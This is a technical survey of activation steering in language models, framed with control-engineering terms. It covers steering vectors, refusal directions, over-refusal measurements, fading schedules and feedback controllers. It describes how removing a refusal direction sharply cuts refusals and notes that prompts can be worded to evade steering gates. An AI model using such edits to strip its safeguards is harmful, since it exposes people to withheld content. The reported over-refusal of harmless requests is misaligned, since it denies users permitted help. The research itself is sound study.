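# Open-loop and closed-loop activation steering for conditional control of language models

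## Activation steering and the control terms used to describe it

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without changing its weights, the parameters learned during training. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and steering edits some of them while the model runs. Researchers have used the technique to make models refuse more or fewer requests, to reduce toxic language, and to change the topic or sentiment of what a model writes.

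The simplest form of activation steering makes the same edit whatever the user has typed. Other forms read the activations first and use them to decide whether to make the edit, or how large to make it. A few keep reading the activations after an edit and use its effect to correct the next one. In control engineering, control is open-loop if it does not depend on any measurement of its own effect, and closed-loop, or feedback, if it measures the result of its earlier action and uses it to choose the next one. A steering method that responds to the user's prompt but does not measure the effect of its own edits is therefore still open-loop.

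### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the output of the last layer to choose the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector for one token at one layer. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) list the sizes of the models they steered. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, and the older Llama 2 13B has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers.

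Layers do not overwrite the vector they receive. Each one adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes back to it. If $a_k$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ writes and $m_k$ is what its other part, a small network called an MLP, writes, then (leaving out some rescaling steps) the activation after layer $\ell$ is

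$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself. Attention moves information from one token to another. The MLP works on one token at a time.

This is why a small edit can have a lasting effect. A vector added at layer 10 stays in the sum that all later layers read unless one of them writes its opposite, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components erase what earlier layers wrote. The edit also spreads across token positions. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) points out that steering the prompt tokens also changes the quantities that attention computes from them, so later layers in effect work on a steered prompt.

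### Concepts as directions

Adding a vector can make a reply more polite instead of turning it into gibberish. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The dot product of the activation with that direction, computed by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, measures how strongly the concept is present. Moving the activation along the direction strengthens the concept.

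In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. Probes, which are small and usually linear classifiers trained to read a concept from activations, succeed across many models and concepts. Steering along single directions changes behaviour in the intended way. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break each activation into a few active components, recover many directions that people can interpret. There are also clear counterexamples, such as concepts that a model spreads over several interacting subspaces. Barez, Wu and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also caution that finding one direction that steers refusal does not show that the model represents refusal only along that direction.

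A second hypothesis could explain some side effects of steering. Models seem to encode more concepts than an activation has dimensions. If so, the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular, only nearly so, and steering along one also moves the activation slightly along others.

### Making a steering vector and applying it

The commonest recipe subtracts averages. Collect one set of prompts that shows the behaviour to be encouraged and another that shows its opposite, record the activations at a chosen layer, and take the difference between the two means. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) writes this difference-in-means vector as

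$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j} b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i} a_i,$$

with $b_j$ the activations of the target set and $a_i$ those of the other.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three casually worded prompts give (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 2). Three formal ones give (4, 5), (5, 7) and (6, 6), with mean (5, 6). Subtracting the casual mean from the formal mean gives the steering vector for formality, $v$ = (3, 4). Dividing $v$ by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). The formality score of an activation $h$ is $r \cdot h$, which averages 2.8 over the casual prompts and 7.8 over the formal ones.

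Steering by addition follows the rule

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Take a new prompt with activation (2, 1) and score 2.0. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 the activation becomes (3.5, 3) and the score rises to 4.5. Every other activation would gain the same 2.5 points, whether it needed them or not. The gain depends on the length of $v$, which matters when reading the literature: some papers use the raw difference and others shrink it to length one, and in this example $\alpha$ = 0.5 on the unit vector would have raised the score by only 0.5. Strengths from two papers are not comparable until one knows which convention each follows.

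*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025, with an early version in 2023) was the first activation-addition work and needed only one pair of prompts. It subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the scaled difference during later runs, which made the generated text warmer.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) subtracted the average activation on the other test items from the average on one class, scaled the result to length one, and added $\alpha$ times that vector at layer 40 for every token. Decoding always used the most probable token, so differences between outputs could not come from random sampling. A run with $\alpha$ = 0 served as the control. Instead of subtracting means, Lee and colleagues pool and centre the two sets of activations and take the direction along which they vary most.

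The other basic edit removes a direction:

$$h' = h - r\,(r \cdot h).$$

The rule needs a unit vector and has no strength to set. For (2, 1) the score is 2.0, so the rule subtracts 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose score is zero. For (5, 5) the score is 7.0, so the rule subtracts 7.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the same point, because the two activations differed only along $r$. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used both rules to test whether one direction governs refusal in chat models. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. The removal covered all layers and token positions, which is a sensible precaution because any later layer can write the direction back into the residual stream.

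The removal rule sets the score to zero, which is not neutral in the example because the casual prompts average 2.8. The edited activation is somewhere that no ordinary prompt had been. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues more generally that nothing guarantees the edited activation is meaningful, and reports that the edit led to nonsense output in one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5.

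### The model as a controlled system

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, treat a generative model as the kind of system that control theory studies. They call for a sensor and an actuator. The sensor turns the activation, which has thousands of entries, into a reading of the feature of interest. The actuator turns a desired change in that reading into a change in the activation. The remaining terms follow, with numbers from the formality example.

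| Control term | In a steered model | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The activation | (3.5, 3) after the first push |
| Input | The vector that the controller adds | (1.5, 2) |
| Measured output | The concept score | 4.5 after the push |
| Setpoint | The score that the controller tries to hold | 7.8, the average for formal prompts |
| Tracking error | Setpoint minus measured score | 3.3 |
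| Gain | How strongly the controller responds to a given error | At a gain of 0.5, a further push of 1.65 along $r$ |
| Disturbance | Any influence that the controller did not choose | The wording and topic of the prompt |

If the score settled at 7.0, the 0.8 gap to the setpoint of 7.8 would be the steady-state error. If it climbed to 8.5 before returning to 7.8, the 0.7 rise above the setpoint would be the overshoot.

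What counts as a disturbance depends on what the system is taken to include. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, track the average activation over many prompts, and their disturbance term covers how individual prompts differ from that average. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, track a single text as the model writes it, and their disturbance term covers fluctuations from one token to the next. In both cases, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out for fixed vectors, the same intervention has different effects on the output in different contexts, because the effect depends on the activation it is applied to and on everything the network computes afterwards.

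The measured output is a number read from inside the model, used as a proxy for the behaviour people care about, such as whether the reply is formal or whether the model refused. A controller can hold a concept score exactly at its setpoint and still fail if the score doesn't track the behaviour. A mean score can also hide variation between tokens. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) measured the score token by token after steering and found that methods calibrated to the same mean score differed widely in how far individual tokens deviated from it.

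### Two places to look for an effect

A controller can react to the result of an action only if it can measure that result afterward. A language model has two sequences of points at which this can be done.

One runs from layer to layer. In the notation of Amo Alonso and Pavone, the controller adds $u_\ell$ to the activation at layer $\ell$ and the next layer transforms the sum:

$$h_{\ell+1} = B_{\ell+1}(h_\ell + u_\ell).$$

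A score read at layer 11 therefore reflects an intervention made at layer 10. A 32-layer model allows at most 31 such steps, and the system being controlled changes at every step because each layer has its own weights. Nguyen and colleagues treat the layer number as time in this way, as does *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), which computes a vector for each layer from the activation found there.

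The other succession runs from token to token. Eshraghi and colleagues fix one layer and read the score there each time the model produces a token, so the succession is as long as the reply. Between two readings, the model finishes its pass through the layers, chooses a token and starts again with that token in its input, so the second reading includes the token's effect on the text. Errors are also harder to repair in this succession. An error noticed at layer 20 can still be repaired before any token appears, but a correction at the tenth token leaves the first nine unchanged.

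### Three costs and how studies measure them

Steering that achieves its aim can still do damage, and three kinds of damage matter for comparing one scheme with another.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Lee and colleagues report that a small model, Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, declined to name two countries that use the euro when they added a refusal vector to every input. Over-refusal is usually measured as the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. This rate is of little use without the refusal rate on harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything never over-refuses. It also depends on the choice of prompts. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process looks more like a dangerous request than a question about currencies does, so a test made only of questions like the one about currencies will make a crude method look better than it is.

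Capability loss is a drop in fluency or task performance. For task performance many papers report MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects with four options each, so that guessing scores 25 percent. For fluency they report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

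Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that assigned each of these tokens a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10.

Nguyen and colleagues measure perplexity in two ways. They computed the steered model's perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, which tests whether it still predicts ordinary prose. They also used a separate model, Mistral-7B, to compute the perplexity of the steered model's own text, which tests whether that text reads naturally. Before any steering, Google's Gemma2-2B had a Wikipedia perplexity of 13.98 and an MMLU score of 53.1 percent, and Llama3-8B had 9.06 and 65.3 percent. The steered models' MMLU scores had margins of 0.3 to 0.55 points over ten runs, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two methods means little. A model can also keep choosing the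 right answers on MMLU while its longer replies become incoherent, and dull, repetitive text can get a good perplexity score.

The last drawback is that steering may lack robustness, meaning it works on the prompts used to develop it but fails on others. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model on one task may not work on another model or in another setting. Robustness has no single metric, so researchers repeat the measurements above on prompts unlike those that produced the vector, such as prompts with other topics or phrasings, or adversarial prompts written to get past a refusal. For adversarial prompts, they usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get an answer the model was supposed to withhold.

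## Always-on steering and its costs

Always-on steering adds the same vector at the same strength to every token of every reply. Whoever deploys it picks the strength once, usually by testing several values on a set of prompts and keeping the one with the best average result. The main objection is that this value may suit few individual prompts.

### The argument against a single strength

The argument has three premises: inputs start at different distances from the target behaviour, they respond by different amounts to the same steering, and each can take only a limited amount of steering before the text degrades. One steering strength can therefore be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.

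The premises establish only that this can happen. Write $b(x)$ for how strongly input $x$ shows the behaviour before steering, $t$ for the target, $g(x)$ for the change that one unit of strength produces (assumed positive), and $M(x)$ for the largest strength the text survives. A strength $\alpha$ works for $x$ if

$$\frac{t - b(x)}{g(x)} \le \alpha \le M(x).$$

One $\alpha$ works for all inputs if the largest lower limit is no higher than the smallest upper limit. In the formality example above, each unit of strength adds 5 points and the target is 7.8. An activation that scores 2.0 needs a strength of 1.16, and one that scores 7.0 needs only 0.16. If replies became incoherent above a score of 11, the activation at 7.0 could be steered with a strength of at most 0.8, and no single strength would work for both. If they became incoherent only above 13, any strength between 1.16 and 1.2 would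 work for both. The argument therefore depends on how large the differences are, which has to be measured.

The condition is also lenient, because it requires only that an input reach the target. Steering can overshoot the desired level of a trait even when the text stays fluent. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, tested whether a steering vector in Llama 3.1 8B could replace a writing task that psychologists use to induce an emotion. Across 100 simulated personas, the vector matched the task's effect for gratitude at one strength, about 2.7, and overshot it at higher strengths.

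### How far apart inputs start

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) ran the most detailed test of always-on steering in ordinary writing, reported in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2026. They steered 13 models, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-in-means vectors for sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic, most of them from 100 contrasting pairs of texts, and applied each vector at 11 strengths from −5 to 5. They tested most settings on 250 source texts.

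Sentiment scores run from −1 to 1. Without steering, a small Llama model's news summaries averaged −0.08, with a spread of 0.5 either way, so some were already cheerful and others were bleak. A steering strength of 1 raised the average to 0.20 but left the spread at 0.5. At a strength of 2, the average reached 0.79 and the spread shrank to 0.1, probably because most summaries were close to the top of the scale.

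How far apart inputs start varies by behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, plotted activations along the line between the average for answers that show a behaviour and the average for answers that do not. The activations form two tight clusters for behaviours that steer well, and wide, overlapping clusters for behaviours that steer badly. A single steering strength therefore works best on behaviours that the model already represents as tight, separate clusters.

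### How differently inputs respond

Steering raises every input's score by the same amount at the steered layer, so differences in response come from the later layers. Braun and colleagues measured these differences on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. For honesty, a question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the matching answer. The researchers computed a vector for each set from 250 examples, added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, and measured how far the model's preference moved toward the matching answer on 500 other questions. The average shift was in the intended direction, but the preference moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions. In individual sets this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent, where 50 percent is no better than chance. Tan and colleagues had reported similar results in 2024.

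In always-on steering, an input that shifts the wrong way is a worse problem than one that responds weakly. A weak response needs more steering strength, but more strength is likely to make a shift in the wrong direction larger.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a thesis on the same experiments, shows that making vectors from more examples would not help much. For most of the 36 behaviours, a vector made from 150 pairs pointed almost the same way as one made from 500, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means the same direction). It mattered more that the examples agreed with each other. Steering was stronger, and moved fewer questions the wrong way, when the activation difference between the matching and non-matching answers pointed in a similar direction from one question to the next. Braun concludes that some behaviours have no single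 direction for a vector to capture.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to disagree with Braun. Across 50 behaviours, they found no relation between the distance separating positive and negative examples and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045). But they measured only that distance, whereas Braun compared it with the scatter of the examples and also checked whether the examples agreed in direction. Both results can be right, because two distant but very scattered groups would count as well separated on Bas and Novak's measure and poorly separated on Braun's.

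The best layer to steer also varies by input. *Where to Steer* (2026) compared steering every input at one fixed layer with steering each at its own best layer. On average, using each input's best layer increased the effect by 55 percent, and that layer was 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama 2 7B Chat and 6.5 layers away in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Picking the best of many layers for each input would produce some gain from noise alone, so 55 percent is an upper limit on the gain a practical selection rule could achieve.

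All of this evidence comes from fairly old, small models, and the reliability experiments covered only multiple-choice answers. Still, the evidence shows that the same steering intervention can have opposite effects on different questions from the same test.

### How much steering a text can take

Every study that raises steering strength far enough finds a point where the text breaks down. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), replies stayed coherent up to a strength of 0.4 and turned into gibberish beyond it. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For most behaviours, the intended trait peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. A minority of behaviours, mostly matters of formatting, kept becoming more visible at higher strengths. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3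 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting. If that average includes the strongest settings, it overstates how much coherence is lost at a well-chosen strength.

The summary experiments show the decline most fully. For the table, a language model (GPT-5 mini) rated 250 summaries at each strength of readability steering, on scales from 0 to 1. "Different word pairs" is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, so it falls as a text becomes more repetitive.

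| Strength | Faithful to the source | Fluent | Different word pairs | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

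Simplicity had reached its full gain by a steering strength of 0.5, with almost no loss of text quality. Strengths above 1 damaged the text without making it any simpler.

Factual errors appear before the text becomes incoherent. The researchers checked 25 news summaries per setting by hand. A one-billion-parameter Llama contradicted the source 4 times without steering, 10 times when steered toward negative sentiment at −1.5, and 9 times when steered toward positive sentiment at 1.5. The corresponding counts for an eight-billion-parameter model were 1, 3 and 4. With only 25 summaries per setting, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but contradictions increased in all four steered settings.

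One example suggests why tolerance for steering varies between inputs. A news article reported that the airline Finnair had faced criticism for wrongly denying that it flew over Ukraine. The small model, steered toward positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Unlike good news, this story can't be summarized both cheerfully and accurately. Braun and colleagues propose that this conflict between source and target causes the errors. It would also explain why sentiment steering produced more contradictions than readability steering, since almost any story can be told in simple words. If they are right, the inputs furthest from the target need the strongest steering and are also the ones where steering is most likely to cause errors.

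Toxicity was the extreme case. Safety-trained models wrote nothing toxic until the steering strength reached about 2, and by then the text was collapsing into loops of repeated swear words. Steering alone therefore could not produce text that was both toxic and coherent at any strength.

Most studies report only averages, and few directly measure how tolerance varies from one input to the next. But ten contradictions in 25 summaries mean that at least 15 summaries had none, at the same strength on the same model. Results also differ between sets of prompts. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that some methods, at moderate strengths, improved answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Higher strengths could reduce the quality of replies to the general requests in UltraFeedback.

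Part of the variation between models is only a matter of units. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used refusal vectors of length one and needed a strength of 100 on Gemma 2 9B but 2.5 on Llama 3 8B. Activations are much longer vectors in some models and layers than in others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with this by expressing strength as a fraction of the activation's own length:

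$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v},$$

where $\hat{v}$ has length one. A strength of 0.3 then means a push of 30 percent at any layer of any model. The rule makes strengths comparable, but it still takes no account of how far an input is from the target.

### Harmless requests and a permanent refusal vector

A single steering strength does the most visible harm with refusal, because the model should refuse some requests and answer others. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) added a refusal vector to every input of two models. They tested 320 harmful requests and 318 harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, and sorted the replies to the harmless requests into full answers, safe partial answers and refusals. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of harmful requests that got through fell from 32.5 to 14.1 percent, but full answers to harmless requests also fell, from 56.3 to 38.4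 percent. Most of that drop was a shift to partial answers, while outright refusals of harmless requests rose from about 5 to 12 percent. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 43 percent of harmless requests without the vector and 48 percent with it.

Choosing a different refusal vector does little to prevent over-refusal. Joad and colleagues extracted 11 vectors from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. Many of the vectors were far from parallel, but increasing the strength of any of them made the model refuse more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. The unsteered model already refused half of the harmless prompts in that test, so the refusal rates do not apply to ordinary use. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) deliberately steered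 two models to refuse harmless queries and found that one direction worked nearly as well as five. Those refusals would be over-refusal in a deployed product. Lee and colleagues responded to the same problem with a gate that controls when steering is applied.

A permanently applied vector can also weaken refusal when it is meant to change a different behavior. When Aravindan and colleagues steered Qwen toward corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or shutdown, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 28.7 to 45.0 percent.

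Their remedy keeps the steering always on but changes the vector. They optimise the ordinary refusal vector until harmful prompts produce the same later-layer activations as under the original vector, while harmless prompts produce those of the unsteered model. With the adjusted vector, Qwen answered 61.3 percent of the harmless requests in full, and 27.5 percent of harmful requests got through. Both figures were better than the unsteered model's, but nearly three quarters of the safety gain from the plain refusal vector was lost. On Llama, the adjusted vector recovered less than half of the lost full answers and lost half of the safety gain. A constant vector can be selective only because later layers respond differently to different inputs, so the method relies on the same variation that makes steering unreliable.

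### Build-up through the attention cache

In practice, an always-on method pushes at every token, and the effects of earlier pushes persist. The examples so far simplify this by treating each reply as a single push.

To avoid repeating work, a model stores a key vector and a value vector for each token at each layer in the attention cache, or KV cache. The key helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value holds the information they get from it. If steering changes a token's activation at layer 10, its keys and values at later layers are computed from the changed activation, and every later token uses them.

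Attention takes a weighted average of the stored values. If $w_i$ is the weight on token $i$ and the matrix $W$ turns activations into values, then, leaving out rescaling and any change in the weights themselves, the next layer reads

$$\sum_i w_i W h'_i = \sum_i w_i W h_i + \alpha S\, W v.$$

Here $S$ is the share of attention that falls on steered tokens. A new token therefore receives the vector directly and also a transformed copy of it through attention to earlier steered tokens. If the system steers only generated tokens, $S$ is small at the start of the first reply and grows as steered text fills the context. A strength tuned on short exchanges would then act like a larger one late in a long conversation. Attention weights sum to one, so $S$ cannot exceed one and the push inherited through attention at this layer levels off, but each further layer passes it on. The steered words also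 influence what follows. Turning steering off leaves both the cache and the words in place. Recomputing the cache without the vector would remove its traces from the stored keys and values, but the steered words would remain.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) shows that a single edit to the cached keys and values changes the text that follows, with no further intervention. The paper gives instability under continuous steering as one reason to prefer a single edit.

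Braun and colleagues offer indirect evidence of build-up in their summaries. When they skipped steering at tokens whose activations had already passed the average of the positive examples, quality improved but control weakened. They suggest that earlier steering had already biased the context enough. That is plausible, but steering fewer tokens would reduce both the damage and the effect even if nothing accumulated.

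### Strengths that fade on a timetable

A simple response to build-up is to start strong and fade. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that constant steering could leave a model repeating one word ("Since Since Since") when it should have been solving a maths problem. Xie replaced the fixed strength with

$$\alpha_t = \alpha \left(\frac{1}{1 + \omega t}\right)^{k},$$

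where $t$ counts generated tokens from zero, $\omega$ sets the rate of decay and $k$ its steepness. Starting strengths of 600 and 400 on two Gemma 2 models fell to about 1 after eight or nine tokens. With $\omega = 1$ and $k = 3$, for instance, a start of 600 drops to 75 at the second token and 22 at the third. After each edit, Xie also scaled the activation back to its original length.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes two other schedules. One lowers the steering strength linearly to zero over a set number of tokens, and the other lowers it exponentially. The paper also describes an abrupt version that steers only the first few positions.

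In all of these schedules, the steering strength depends only on the token count. Two replies are steered equally strongly at their fifth token, even if one has already started reasoning step by step and the other has not. The control is still open-loop, and the schedule does not respond to the input either. Fading helps when the early tokens determine how the reply continues, as they often do in step-by-step reasoning, because the text the model has already written keeps it working through the problem. Xie compares the effect to adding a guiding word to the end of the prompt. Fading works less well for a trait such as a cheerful tone, which has to last until the final sentence.

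### Where always-on steering makes sense

Always-on steering needs only a stored vector, a number that sets its strength, and one addition per token. It steers every prompt, so it doesn't depend on a detector to recognize harmful ones. With gated steering, a harmful prompt that the detector misses is left entirely unsteered, and an attacker can try to word prompts to evade the detector.

Always-on steering also suits traits that belong in every reply, since there is no need to decide when to steer. Xie used a constant strength to make Gemma 2 9B write only in lower case. With steering and no written instruction, the model succeeded on 95.6 percent of test prompts, compared with 80.0 percent when the prompt asked for lower case without steering. Bas and Novak found that steering expressed personality traits slightly better than prompting did (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100). It was much worse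 than prompting at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which requires knowledge as well as manner.

Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering, because it is also simple and applies to every reply. In the summary experiments, it barely affected text quality. On the smallest Llama, a prompt asking for optimism raised sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, about as much as steering at a strength of 1. Only stronger steering raised it much further. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective. Braun and colleagues got their best results by combining them. On Gemma 3 12B, an encouraging prompt with a steering strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as much as steering alone at 1.5, and 0.5 is well within the range where the summaries stayed fluent and accurate.

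## What separates open-loop, scheduled and closed-loop steering

The fading schedules above depend only on the token count. Most other alternatives to always-on steering use a measurement, usually of the prompt or an activation, but that alone does not make them closed-loop.

### Open loop, feedforward, feedback and gain scheduling

*Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of lecture slides on process control, uses the example of a boiler drum, which supplies steam to other equipment and takes in fresh water to replace it. The water level in the drum has to stay constant. If the water pump runs at a fixed rate, the control is open-loop, and the level drifts as soon as the demand for steam changes.

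A boiler's feedback controller measures the water level in the drum, compares it with the setpoint and adjusts the pump. It corrects a deviation whatever the cause, and designing it takes little knowledge of how the boiler works. But it can't act until the level has moved, and a small drum leaves little time for the correction.

A feedforward controller measures the steam flow instead, and pumps in as much water as the steam takes out. It can act before the water level changes, but it is still open-loop because it never checks the level. It would not correct for a leak or for a mistake in the formula that turns steam flow into pump speed. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) explains that feedforward in general requires a good model of the process, and that without one the corrections may be the wrong size or come at the wrong time. Plants normally combine the two, using feedforward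 for most of the correction and feedback for the remaining error.

Gain scheduling adjusts a controller's settings as operating conditions change, using a table that engineers prepare in advance. Autopilots on commercial jets, for example, look up their settings by speed and altitude. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) classes gain scheduling as open-loop adaptation because nothing measures whether the new settings improved performance. The table assumes a fixed relation between the operating condition and the way the system responds. If that relation changes, the table supplies the wrong settings and nothing in the scheme corrects them.

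This classification covers only the choice of settings, and it is easy to misread. In Åström and Hägglund's *Advanced PID Control* (2006), a gain-scheduled system often has two loops. An ordinary feedback controller runs the process, and the schedule adjusts that controller from outside. Åström and Murray's version, with the signs rearranged, is

$$u = u_{\text{ff}} + K(x_d)\,(x_d - x),$$

where $x_d$ is the desired state, $x$ the measured or estimated one, and $u_{\text{ff}}$ a feedforward term. The schedule supplies the gain $K(x_d)$, and the bracket is plain feedback. So an autopilot can choose its gains open-loop while it flies the aircraft closed-loop.

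Steering methods described as gain scheduling may have no inner feedback loop whose gains could be scheduled. For example, a method that reads the prompt, looks up a strength and adds the vector has no such loop, and a control engineer would more naturally call it feedforward. Industrial experience with gain scheduling is encouraging, but much of it comes from systems in which feedback was already correcting the schedule's errors.

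Whether a schedule is part of a feedback loop depends on the variable that drives it. Åström and Hägglund allow this variable to be an external signal, the controller's own output or the measured output of the process. The controller usually doesn't affect an external signal, such as a factory's production rate. If the measured output drives the schedule, each lookup depends on the controller's earlier actions, so the schedule becomes part of a loop.

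Schedules can also fail while the setting is changing, even when every fixed setting works. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Gain Scheduling* describes an example from Shamma and Athans (1991), in which a vibrating system has a resonant frequency that depends on a parameter $\theta$ between −1 and 1. The scheduled controller is stable with good safety margins at any constant $\theta$, and the response looks identical at all of them. When $\theta$ varies as $\cos(2t)$, the system becomes unstable. Theory guarantees good behavior only if the parameter changes slowly enough. Similarly, testing a steering method at several fixed strengths does not show that it will work when the strength jumps from token to token.

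### A test for closed-loop control

The textbook definitions rely on a cycle. Åström and Murray call a system closed-loop when its two parts influence each other, and open-loop when one of those connections is cut. Landau and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the result of an adjustment is fed back for comparison. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1985) describes adaptation as continuously monitoring how a system responds to control actions.

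Steering is closed-loop when the controller's earlier edits affect the measurements it uses to choose later ones. Let $y_t$ be the measurement at step $t$ and $u_t$ the controller's edit at that step. The loop is closed if $u_t$ depends on $y_t$, and $y_t$ depends on some earlier edit $u_s$, with $s < t$. One can test this by running the model twice on the same prompt with the same random seed, changing one early edit in the second run. If a later measurement differs, and that difference can alter a later edit, the loop is closed.

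A gate that reads only the prompt fails the test for closed-loop steering, because it takes its reading before the first edit, so no edit can change that reading. If the model complies with a harmful request despite the steering, the gate makes no further adjustment. Lee and colleagues built a gate of this kind for refusal.

Passing the test doesn't make a method better. A prompt gate with an accurate detector may well work better than a feedback controller with a poor sensor. A loop can also be unintentional. Landau and colleagues describe vibration-cancelling systems in which a sensor measures the incoming disturbance and an actuator counteracts it. The design is feedforward, but in practice the actuator also shakes the sensor, so the reading includes the effect of the controller's own output. This creates a positive feedback loop, which the designer has to keep stable while also cancelling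 the vibration.

### A controller for one number

A single number is enough to show what feedback adds. Let $x$ be a concept score, $u$ the steering strength and $d$ a disturbance from the text, and suppose that at each step

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.8x + 0.5u + d.$$

The target is 1. Left alone, the score keeps 80 percent of its value at each step, and a unit of steering adds half a point. (A real model is far less tidy.)

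Once the score stops changing, $x_{\text{next}} = x$, so $x = (0.5u + d)/0.2$. A constant strength of $u = 0.4$ therefore brings the score to the target of 1 only when $d = 0$. If a gloomy topic adds a steady disturbance of $d = -0.1$, the score settles at 0.5. Always-on steering can miss its target in this way when its strength is tuned on one kind of prompt and used on another.

Now add a correction proportional to the tracking error $e = 1 - x$:

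$$u = 0.4 + K(1 - x).$$

Substituting this into the first equation gives a rule for the error:

$$e_{\text{next}} = (0.8 - 0.5K)\,e - d.$$

The steady-state error is $-d/(0.2 + 0.5K)$. With $K = 1$ and $d = -0.1$ it is $0.1/0.7$, or about 0.14, so the score settles at about 0.86.

The score settles only if the multiplier $0.8 - 0.5K$ lies between −1 and 1, because each step multiplies any departure from the settled value by this number. That requires $K$ between −0.4 and 3.6. Above $K = 1.6$ the multiplier is negative, so each correction overshoots the settled value and the next one reverses direction. In the table, the score starts at 1, and the disturbance of −0.1 then begins.

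| Gain $K$ | Multiplier | Score over the next four steps | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.90, 0.82, 0.76, 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.90, 0.87, 0.86, 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3.4 | −0.9 | 0.90, 0.99, 0.91, 0.98 | 0.95, after long oscillation |
| 4 | −1.2 | 0.90, 1.02, 0.88, 1.05 | Never; the swings grow |

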